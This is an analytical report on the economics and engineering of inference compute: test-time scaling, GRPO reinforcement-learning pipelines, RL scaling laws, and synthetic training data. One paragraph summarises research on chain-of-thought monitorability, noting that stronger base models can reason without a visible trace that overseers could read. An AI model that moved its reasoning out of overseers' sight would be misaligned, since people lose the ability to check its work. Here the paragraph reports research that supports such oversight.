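The results for trace length depended on the model. Agarwal and colleagues split each model's traces into short and long at that model's median length, and split the questions into easier and harder at the median difficulty. They then compared accuracy on questions that had both short and long traces. In the following table, Qwen3-32B is another Alibaba model, and GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

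| Model | Easy questions, short traces | Easy questions, long traces | Hard questions, short traces | Hard questions, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

On easy questions, every model was more accurate with short traces. On hard questions, Qwen3-32B was twice as accurate with long traces as with short ones, while R1 was less accurate with long ones. The paper attributes this difference to the reinforcement-learning method each developer used, which is plausible, but it tested too few models to confirm it.

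The table also doesn't show that cutting a trace short would improve the answer. A trace may be long because the attempt has already gone wrong and the model is trying to repair it. But length is easy to measure, so an operator can use it to choose among attempts. With R1, the software can start many attempts, stop when the first few finish, and take a vote among those, which saves the compute needed to complete the rest. With Qwen3-32B on hard problems, the same method would discard the better attempts.

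Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 improved only up to the amount of compute per task used in their training, so a model trained on traces of up to 100,000 tokens would have done no better with a million. He believes that some newer models keep improving beyond their training range, that AI companies began to master this only in the past year, and that it may so far hold only in some domains. He calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation, and proposes measuring how far past the training range the gains continue and how steep they are compared with the gains inside it.

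Outsiders mostly can't check this, because companies don't publish how much compute each training task used. If Tillman is right, inference chips have become more valuable at deployment. A company whose model stops improving at 100,000 tokens has no use for more compute on a single trace, however important the question, but if the model keeps improving, the company is limited by its budget.

### Logarithmic returns and falling token prices

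As in OpenAI's charts for o1, returns are often logarithmic, meaning that accuracy rises by a similar amount each time an operator multiplies compute by the same factor. For repeated attempts, the formula above suggests why. At least one attempt at a question is likely to be correct once k exceeds about 1/p. Ten attempts are enough for questions with a success rate above roughly one in ten, and a hundred for those above one in a hundred. If a benchmark has about the same number of questions in each tenfold range of success rates, each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar number of questions likely to yield at least one correct attempt.

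Suppose a benchmark's problems have success rates spread evenly across the five factors of ten from certainty down to 1 in 100,000, and that a perfect verifier is available. At StepFun's optimistic estimate of $0.21 per million tokens for DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, a 32,768-token trace costs about 0.7 cents in chip time.

| Attempts per question | Questions solved | Chip cost per question |
|---|---|---|
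| 1 | 9% | $0.007 |
| 10 | 25% | $0.07 |
| 100 | 45% | $0.69 |
| 1,000 | 65% | $6.90 |
| 10,000 | 84% | $69 |

Going from 25% to 45% costs 62 cents a question, while the slightly smaller step from 65% to 84% costs $62. Real benchmarks have other mixtures of difficulty, so the curve bends, and it has to flatten as it approaches 100%. For long traces, the logarithmic shape is an observation without an equally simple derivation, and how long it lasts varies between models.

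If the price per token falls tenfold, an operator can move down one row in the same table without spending more, gaining 16 to 20 percentage points. A second tenfold fall moves the operator down only one more row. Prices have to keep falling exponentially to produce steady gains, and an operator who wants faster progress has to spend more.

Longer answers have offset much of the benefit of lower token prices. In Epoch AI's tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on its extended thinking mode multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. Together, these changes increased output tokens by a factor of 20 to 60, so the price per token would have had to fall by the same factor to keep the cost of an answer constant. A low price per token is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a solved task, which also depends on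 the length of each attempt, the number of attempts and the share that succeed.

### What reasoning is worth in training compute

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much additional pre-training would have produced the same improvement as reasoning. Its researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute used for the corresponding model without reasoning.

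On GPQA Diamond, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to using about nine times as much pre-training compute. Across GPQA and two sets of competition mathematics problems, estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models had most likely needed less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. On these tests, developers therefore got the equivalent of a roughly tenfold larger pre-training run by adding a little training compute and a lot of inference compute.

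Users can turn off extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes it possible to roughly separate the gains from reasoning training and from longer thinking. Epoch AI compared the model in both modes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that the two contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, each would account for a factor of about three.

These numbers are uncertain, as Epoch AI itself stresses. The curves are based on few models. No one outside the companies knows for certain which base model each reasoning model was built from, and the calculation doesn't exclude other improvements made at the same time. The size of the gain also depends on how many tokens the model may use, so there is no single correct value. Benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with checkable answers, on which reasoning models do best. Even so, only about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined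 showed essentially no improvement. The gains were slight in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken.

The factor of three helps estimate when longer thinking takes less compute than more training. For Ord's round-number model, tripling the training compute would take another 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while making each thousand-token answer fifteen times as long would take another 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer. Longer thinking therefore uses less compute for the same improvement until the model has given about 4 billion answers. After that, more training uses less, provided it goes into more data and not into a larger model that takes more compute to run. Popular services exceed 4 billion answers, but most of those answers don't need long traces. A company can reserve longer thinking for hard questions, whereas it has to spend all the training compute before the first answer.

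### Training a model that will make many attempts

A developer who expects to sample a model many times per question should also train a different model. The usual guide for pre-training is the Chinchilla rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues derived in 2022. They found that, for a fixed amount of training compute, prediction error is lowest with about 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, and developers of small models already depart from it to make serving cheaper. Roberts and colleagues included both that compute and the benefit of repeated attempts.

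One of their two models adds a term for the number of attempts to the Chinchilla formula for error:

$$L(N,D,k)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+\frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens, and k is the number of attempts. E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. The developer minimises L within a training budget of 6ND and an inference budget of 2Nk per output token. Halving the model's size lets the developer use twice as much data and make twice as many attempts within the same budgets. The term for model size gets worse, but the other two improve. The best N is therefore smaller than under the Chinchilla rule, where only the data term compensates for a smaller model.

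Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. To test the prediction, they trained 21 of these on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. At a fixed training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and a fixed inference budget, the best of the small, heavily trained models beat the best conventional one on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for one with 455 million. The 6ND and 2Nk rules imply that the small model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or roughly 3,100 per parameter, and made 27 attempts, while the larger one was trained on about 9 billion tokens, close to the recommended 20 per parameter, and made two.

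Fine-tuning the models on three of the tasks reduced the advantage of heavy training but didn't remove it. The scores count a question as solved if any attempt is correct, so achieving them in practice would require a perfect verifier, which most applications lack. Both kinds of model failed almost completely on some tasks; the best score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 0.14%. The largest model was about a thousandth the size of a frontier model. The paper extends its forecasts to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, but nobody has tested them at that scale.

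The repeated-attempts formula suggests that the result should stop holding when the smaller model is too unlikely to succeed. For difficult questions, the number of attempts needed is proportional to 1/p and the compute per attempt is proportional to N, so the compute per solution is proportional to N/p. A model a tenth the size therefore uses less compute only if its chance of success on each attempt is more than a tenth of the larger model's. Small models easily meet this condition on routine questions, but on a research problem their chance of success may be so close to zero that they save no compute.

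Access to inference chips therefore also affects pre-training. A developer with plenty of inference capacity can spend its training budget on a smaller model and compensate by making more attempts at each problem, at least where it has a good verifier. Without that capacity, it needs a model that finds the answer in one or two attempts.

### How much comes from the base model

One objection to crediting inference with these gains at all is that longer traces may only draw out an ability that the base model (the model after pre-training and before post-training) already has, in which case pre-training is still the real source of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the field's various methods are "mostly *harnessing*" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind*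 (2026) similarly describes the work that led to reasoning models as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form chains of thought.

With the first of these essays, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability given to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

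These data weaken the objection for the years in which reasoning models arrived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly the same although they are almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. But a curve this flat is hard to reconcile with the idea that better base models explain the whole change in OpenAI's products. Pre-training has clearly been contributing again since early 2026.

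In a separate check on open models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) measured how quickly reasoning models improve on Epoch AI's index of general capability when base-model perplexity is held constant. They improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Roughly half the progress therefore came from something that base-model perplexity doesn't capture. That half includes better post-training as well as longer traces, so it is an upper bound on what test-time compute alone contributed. Ivanov is unsure whether the 52% figure applies to closed models.

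Other evidence comes from tests in which models must answer without writing out any reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, because supervisors who rely on a model's reasoning trace can't see what it works out silently. They found that models with lower base-model perplexity reason better without a trace, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the LessWrong writer draganover (2026), collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better reasoning without a trace.

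This supports part of the objection. Better pre-training can replace some written reasoning, so a task that takes thousands of reasoning tokens today may need few or none on a later model. Forecasts of demand for inference chips that multiply today's trace lengths by the future number of users could therefore be too high.

But Wang and colleagues' finding about performance without a trace doesn't show how much a trace adds, which is what the objection is about. A better base model could narrow the gap between performance with and without a trace, leave it unchanged, or widen it by making each written step more reliable. In the repeated-attempts formula, a better base model raises p, and doubling a small p roughly halves the number of attempts needed for the same result. A better model can also solve some questions that a weaker one could not solve in any number of attempts. Pre-training and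 test-time compute make each other more valuable in this way, so the success of one is poor evidence against the other.

Reasoning that a model doesn't write out can also use extra inference compute. One architectural change that improves such reasoning, according to draganover, is looping, in which a model passes each token through the same layers several times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly works this way. Tillman counts the number of loops as a form of test-time compute, along with the length of a reasoning trace and the number of agents working together. A looped model may write fewer tokens but need more arithmetic for each one, so token counts are a less reliable guide to how much inference compute an answer has used.

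## Reinforcement learning: training that consists largely of generating text

Developers also use inference compute before releasing a model, for reinforcement learning. Researchers call each complete attempt at a training problem a rollout. Generating a rollout is ordinary inference, so how much reinforcement learning a developer can do depends partly on how fast its chips generate text.

### One training step with GRPO

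DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Most open-weight models now use some variant of it, according to the SemiAnalysis article *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026).

Each training step starts with a batch of problems. Copies of the model on the generating chips write a group of rollouts, usually 8 or 16, for each problem. A scoring program then gives each rollout a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

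Next, the algorithm compares each rollout with the rest of its group. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the formula for a rollout's advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\delta}$$

Here r is the rollout's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, it has an advantage of +3.87 and the others have −0.26, so a correct rollout has a larger effect when correct rollouts are rare.

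The updating chips then run the rollouts through the model again, this time with a backward pass. They adjust the weights to make the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely. To limit the size of the change, the software computes a ratio ρ for each token, which is its probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The update maximises the average over all tokens of

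$$\min\left(\rho\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

With ε at 0.2, for example, the objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token from a good rollout once that token has become 20% more likely. Finally, the updating chips send the new weights to the generating chips, and the model generates new rollouts for the next step. Training can't keep reusing the old ones, because they increasingly show what an earlier version of the model would have done.

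GRPO's predecessor, PPO, uses a second model, called a critic, to estimate how good a rollout is. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory but requires several rollouts per problem. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and Kourabi (2025) expected the leading companies to keep using private variants of PPO, so the details of their compute accounting may differ.

A group in which every rollout gets the same reward teaches the model nothing, because every advantage is zero. If the model solves a problem with probability p, this happens to a group of G rollouts with probability

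$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each rollout, the chance that all 16 rollouts in a group succeed or all fail is 44% when p is 5% or 95%, and 85% when p is 1%. When p is 50%, this almost never happens. Bigger groups help with hard problems. With 64 rollouts, the size Chen and colleagues mention for tasks such as writing low-level GPU programs, the 44% falls to about 4%, but each problem takes four times as much generation. Developers therefore look for problems of medium difficulty and have to keep replacing them as the model improves.

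### How much of the chip time goes to generation

By the usual rules, generating T tokens with a model of N active parameters takes 2NT FLOP, and updating the model on them takes 6NT. Generation is therefore a quarter of the arithmetic. Its share of the time is larger because decoding often leaves the arithmetic units waiting for memory. If generation runs at utilisation u₁, the update runs at u₂, and the update uses a fraction a of the generated tokens, then

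$$\text{generation's share of chip time}=\frac{2/(a\,u_1)}{2/(a\,u_1)+6/u_2}$$

Suppose utilisation is, for example, 10% for generation and 40% for the update. If the update uses every rollout, generation takes 20 units of time and the update 15, so generation accounts for 57% of the total. If the developer discards half the rollouts before the update, generation takes 40 units for the same 15-unit update, and its share rises to 73%.

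Generation's share of the time depends on the ratio of the two utilisations, not on their level. When the developer keeps every rollout, generation takes half the time if the update's utilisation is three times that of generation, and 40% if it is twice as high. In its estimates of research spending, Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning as a whole. The illustrative figures average 23% over the whole step, which is above Epoch AI's range for reinforcement learning, so the figure for at least one phase is probably somewhat too high.

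The formula also leaves out some inference, including prefill. When a program can't check the answer, as in writing or strategy, developers often have another model judge the rollouts against a written list of criteria, which adds inference but no computation to the update. Patel and Kourabi report that OpenAI and Alibaba have both trained models this way.

### Measured shares

Gholipour and colleagues timed GRPO training of Qwen3-32B on 16 Huawei Ascend 910B chips. Their system ran generation, scoring, the update and weight transfer one after another. For realism, they matched prompt and response lengths to October 2024 traffic on a Microsoft Azure service. Over the first 60 steps, generation took 49% of the average step time. When they lengthened the responses to imitate long reasoning, it took 58%. They also cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for very long outputs, more than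 90%.

Zhang and colleagues report in *SortedRL* that generating rollouts takes up to 70% of training time when rollouts can run to 16,000 tokens. Longer rollouts raise this share because decoding slows as the KV cache grows, while the update processes all the tokens of a finished text in parallel.

These shares include time when chips sit idle. A synchronous system finishes all its rollouts before it updates the model, so the slowest rollout determines when the update can start. In one batch of 512 that Zhang and colleagues examined, 80% finished within 3,000 tokens, but about 5% continued up to the limit. As the short rollouts finish, the chips still have to read all the weights, but for fewer sequences. In an end-to-end test, idle capacity during generation fell from 74% to under 6% when the software started more rollouts than it could run at once and updated the model on the short ones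 first. A high generation share in a simple system is therefore partly a scheduling problem, which a developer can fix without buying chips.

Chen and colleagues ran more elaborate systems in which some chips generated rollouts while others updated the model. For one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, they used 192 Nvidia H200s to generate and 64 to update. Even with three times as many chips generating as updating, the updating chips were idle 30% of the time. Rollout lengths varied so much that the software started far more rollouts than it needed and discarded 60% of them. In a run with GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, they used 128 chips for each job, and the updating chips were idle 74% of the time. On average, the model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, and it learned nothing from the rollouts for those problems.

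The rates Chen and colleagues measured imply that keeping the updating chips busy would have taken about 270 generating chips in the Qwen run and 640 in the GLM-5 run, assuming output grows in proportion to the number of chips. Generation would then have used 81% and 83% of all the chips, respectively. These were modest runs on open-source software, and the updating chips in the Qwen run reached only 10.5% utilisation. Frontier companies can probably do better in both phases. Still, the runs show that generation can need most of the chips even when the two jobs overlap.

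### Why agents add waiting time

When a developer trains a model to work as an agent, each rollout alternates between writing and acting. For a programming task, the model writes a command, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) runs it, and the model waits for the result before it continues. During the wait, its KV cache either occupies memory on the generating chip or has to be moved to slower storage and back. A rollout may include dozens of these waits, and a better AI chip doesn't shorten them because most sandboxes run on ordinary processors.

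Starting the sandboxes can also take time. In a third run, Chen and colleagues tried up to 960 simultaneous rollouts, each with at least one sandbox. This exceeded their account's limit with the sandbox provider, and some sandboxes took an hour to start. Cutting the number of simultaneous rollouts to 96 avoided the failures but left the chips underused. In a later step of the same experiment, one rollout took just over two hours (7,500 seconds).

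In the Qwen and GLM-5 runs, however, the model's generation took more time than the sandboxes did. Tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51 during the GLM-5 run. Because the model has to read the text each call returns, prefill became a larger share of the work. Prefill depends on arithmetic speed, so an H20 should be less competitive with an H100 on these rollouts than on one long, uninterrupted trace.

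### Asynchronous training and stale data

In asynchronous training, generation and updating run continuously on separate chips. A common method is PipelineRL, which sends new weights to the generating chips during rollouts. The chips continue each rollout with the new weights but keep the KV cache that the old weights produced, so several versions of the model can contribute to one rollout.

This saves time, but the model is then updated on stale data, which is text generated by its older versions. The ratio ρ partly corrects for this by weighting each token according to how much its probability has changed. But the correction becomes less reliable as the versions drift apart, and very stale data can make training unstable. Developers therefore limit how far apart the versions may be. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports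 the best results with a limit of eight updates. It also compares PipelineRL with an older method that generates a large batch and then makes several updates from it. Both reached about the same final performance, but PipelineRL needed less compute because its chips spent less time idle.

An agent's sandbox can also become stale. Some systems pause a slow rollout and resume it after a model update. The new version then starts with the earlier version's half-finished edits, and its reward or penalty depends on the combined result. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to a low success rate in one of their runs.

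The chips that generate text and the chips that update the model can produce different results from identical weights, because their software rounds numbers differently. Khatri and colleagues found that using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, where the differences were largest, raised their baseline method's highest achievable pass rate from 52% to 61%. In mixture-of-experts models, a small rounding difference can also send a token to a different expert. A developer who wants to generate rollouts on one make of chip and update the model on another probably has to work harder to keep these differences small.

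### A training run across two continents

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large asynchronous run in detail. Cursor, which makes AI programming software, started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters (32 billion active per token) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the model's pre-training on data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

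The reinforcement learning used GPUs in three regions. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the generation for Cursor on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each step, the updating cluster uploaded the new weights to ordinary cloud storage. The full model is hundreds of gigabytes, but each step changed the weights so little that a compressed list of the differences was only a few gigabytes. Each generating cluster downloaded the list and rebuilt the model from it, without a direct connection to the updating cluster. To deal with the rounding problem, the generating software recorded which experts it had used for each token, and the updating software used the same ones, except for a few recorded choices that were implausible.

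On Cursor's own test of programming tasks, Kimi K2.5 scores 36.0 and Composer 2 scores 61.3. Both the extra pre-training and the reinforcement learning contributed to the gain. Throughout Cursor's reinforcement learning run, the average score rose, and so did the rate at which at least one of several attempts succeeded. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already have found in many tries. If so, the average score should rise while the second measure stays about the same.

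Before Composer 2, Patel and Kourabi pointed in 2025 to a similar run, INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that Prime Intellect trained with chips around the world. Pre-training can occupy tens of thousands of chips at once and works best when fast links connect them in one place. In reinforcement learning, only the model update needs chips connected this way. Inference chips that are too scattered or too weakly connected for pre-training can therefore still help train a frontier model. Export rules and monitoring schemes built around large clusters could miss this use.

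### A scaling law with a ceiling

Before 2025, nobody had published a law for reinforcement learning comparable to the scaling laws for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues proposed one after experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s. If R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, its pass rate after compute C is

$$R_C=R_0+(A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

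A is the ceiling, the pass rate that training approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis. With B at 2, close to the value in one of the paper's fits, the model makes 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

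In most of the experiments, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and tested it on 1,000 similar problems held out of training. To check whether the law could predict results, they fitted the curve to the first half of a run and compared it with the second half. The curve closely predicted the second half in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours and in one of 100,000. The prediction also held for Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta. Based on repeated runs, the uncertainty in A was about two percentage points.

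Some choices affected mainly the speed of learning, such as how the algorithm scales the advantages. Others raised the ceiling:

- **Longer rollouts.** Raising the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling.
- **More problems per update.** Small batches looked better at first, but large ones overtook them.
- **A larger model.** Llama 4 Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute.

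The effect of longer rollouts supports the argument for inference chips, because memory bandwidth matters most when generating long texts. The effect of model size, however, shows that pre-training still limits how much a developer can gain from more rollouts. The ceiling applies only to one model and one set of training problems. A developer who reaches it can find new problems or start from a better model, so the law doesn't imply a limit for reinforcement learning as a whole.

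### Ord's estimate of the returns

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimated that reinforcement-learning compute must increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. He derived this from the two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show the AIME score as each kind of compute increases about 100-fold. The score rises from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference, and about half as steeply, from about 33% to 66%, with more reinforcement learning. The charts plot compute on a logarithmic axis, so at half the slope the same gain takes four factors of ten instead of two.

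Ord checked the estimate against a later OpenAI chart for o1 and its successor o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase in training compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%. He also compared finished models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 matched o1's results with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but this comparison is weak support because Ord had to assume that OpenAI had increased training tenfold again.

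The number is approximate. Taken literally, the o1 chart implies that raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much reinforcement learning, and the o3 chart implies about 7,400 times. Ord attributes the weak returns to how little the model learns from each rollout. In pre-training, every token provides a correct answer to learn from, whereas a rollout of thousands of tokens may provide only one piece of information, whether it was right or wrong.

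Ord argued that the early gains nevertheless took little extra compute because reinforcement learning started so small. If o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pre-training and o3's used 10%, the tenfold increase raised total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that scaling with so little added compute was nearly over and that most further gains would have to come from more inference at deployment. In October he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability, while his revised version in November, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allowed for "another jump or two".

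Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence was too thin for the 10,000-fold figure. That figure rests on a few points from charts whose compute axes had no numbers, although Ord's revised version reproduces a labelled copy that confirms the 100-fold range. The more serious objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, which used much less compute than OpenAI did, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a GRPO baseline. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would reduce 10,000 to 100, making reinforcement learning as effective as inference. Epoch AI also thought OpenAI had had little reason to make o1's reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a small part of the total training cost.

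Later results from Cursor give some support to Ord. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, Composer 1.5 used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as Composer 1 on the same pre-trained base. In Cursor's report, it scored six to nine points higher on three programming benchmarks. That is about five to seven points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, compared with about 16 on AIME in OpenAI's charts. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, and Cursor made other changes too, but the gain was modest for a company with good reason to train efficiently.

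The law with a ceiling is another reason not to extend Ord's estimate very far. His estimate comes from a straight line that he assumes is the middle of an S-curve. Near the ceiling, no amount of extra compute would produce the same gain, but new training problems or a better base model could start a new, steeper curve. His figure reasonably describes how OpenAI's early reasoning models improved on one mathematics exam. His longer projection, that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, depends on slopes that may already have changed.

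Epoch AI also objected that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Reaching about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December, for about a third of the price. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend because small models do unusually well on them. If costs did fall tenfold a year, a company with a tenth of its rival's inference compute could offer the same capability on the same scale about a year later, but it would still be behind on the newest capabilities.

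Ord and Epoch AI agree that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. Companies will put more compute into inference at deployment if the returns to reinforcement learning are as poor as Ord thinks, and into generating more rollouts if they are better.

### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened in 2026

OpenAI released o3 only four months after o1. In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that if companies kept increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every few months, it would perhaps within a year match that of the largest training runs, which then exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow.

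The forecast used DeepSeek-R1 as a rough starting point. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning generated about 2 trillion tokens and took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the compute used for pre-training. That was probably too high. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 H800 GPU-hours for the experimental version, R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute. At 20% utilisation, this would be about 7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly an eighth of Epoch AI's figure. The difference hardly affects the forecast, because with tenfold growth every four months, reinforcement learning would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about nine months from the higher starting point and about 13 from the lower one.

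In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training. In November Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level but were probably close. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in SemiAnalysis in January 2026 that companies were "laser focused on scaling compute for RL". Digital Applied reports that Cursor used more compute for Composer 1.5's reinforcement learning than had gone into pre-training its base model.

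Figures from Anthropic show that the tenfold pace did not last, at least there. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each (quoted in the Chinese technology press by 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that McCandlish clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate for R1 in January 2025, tenfold growth every four months would have led to about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by September 2026, 600 times McCandlish's upper bound. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

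Epoch AI was therefore right that such rapid growth could not continue, but progress has not visibly slowed. Epoch AI later found that the best score on its index of general capability had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist examined each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) and found that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist thinks this may simply be because Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

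That explanation fits the timing, but so do others. OpenAI's pre-training also improved faster from early 2026, and Epoch AI had said in its original forecast that better data and algorithms might keep progress fast after compute growth slowed. Anthropic's total doesn't separate reinforcement learning from pre-training. Anthropic's chief science officer published a loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but it measures models before reinforcement learning begins. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from generating more rollouts.

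## Synthetic data: using models to write training material

Developers can also save what a model writes and use it as ordinary training text for another model. This synthetic data is a product of inference compute that a company can store, copy or sell. Inference chips therefore have another part in building models, but the company that trains on the text need not be the one that ran the chips.

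### Rewriting web pages

Much of the synthetic text in pre-training consists of rewritten web pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes the usual process. Developers filter mainly at the start, by selecting good pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A model then rewrites each page, either as clear prose in the style of Wikipedia or as a question-and-answer conversation. Most of the facts still come from the original page. Developers then train a new model on the rewritten text mixed with ordinary web text.

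*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared many versions of this process and used the best to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. Synthetic text raised scores by 4.7 to 5.2 points across student models of four sizes, while changing the random seed moved scores by less than half a point. In other tests, every mixture from 10% to 90% synthetic text beat the ordinary data, and mixtures with 60–80% did best. The student models still needed original web text for common sense and variety of language.

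*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) tested how far inference can make up for a shortage of real text. Its 300-million-parameter model had only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited training compute. With 32 rewrites of each document, the model predicted web text as well as if it had 1.48 times as much real data. Joining the rewrites of a document into one long text raised this to 1.64 times, and lengthening documents with generated reasoning raised it to 1.80. If a rewrite is about as long as its source, the method without joining or lengthening used 6.4 billion synthetic tokens to gain the benefit of 96 million more real ones, or about 67 synthetic tokens for each real one.

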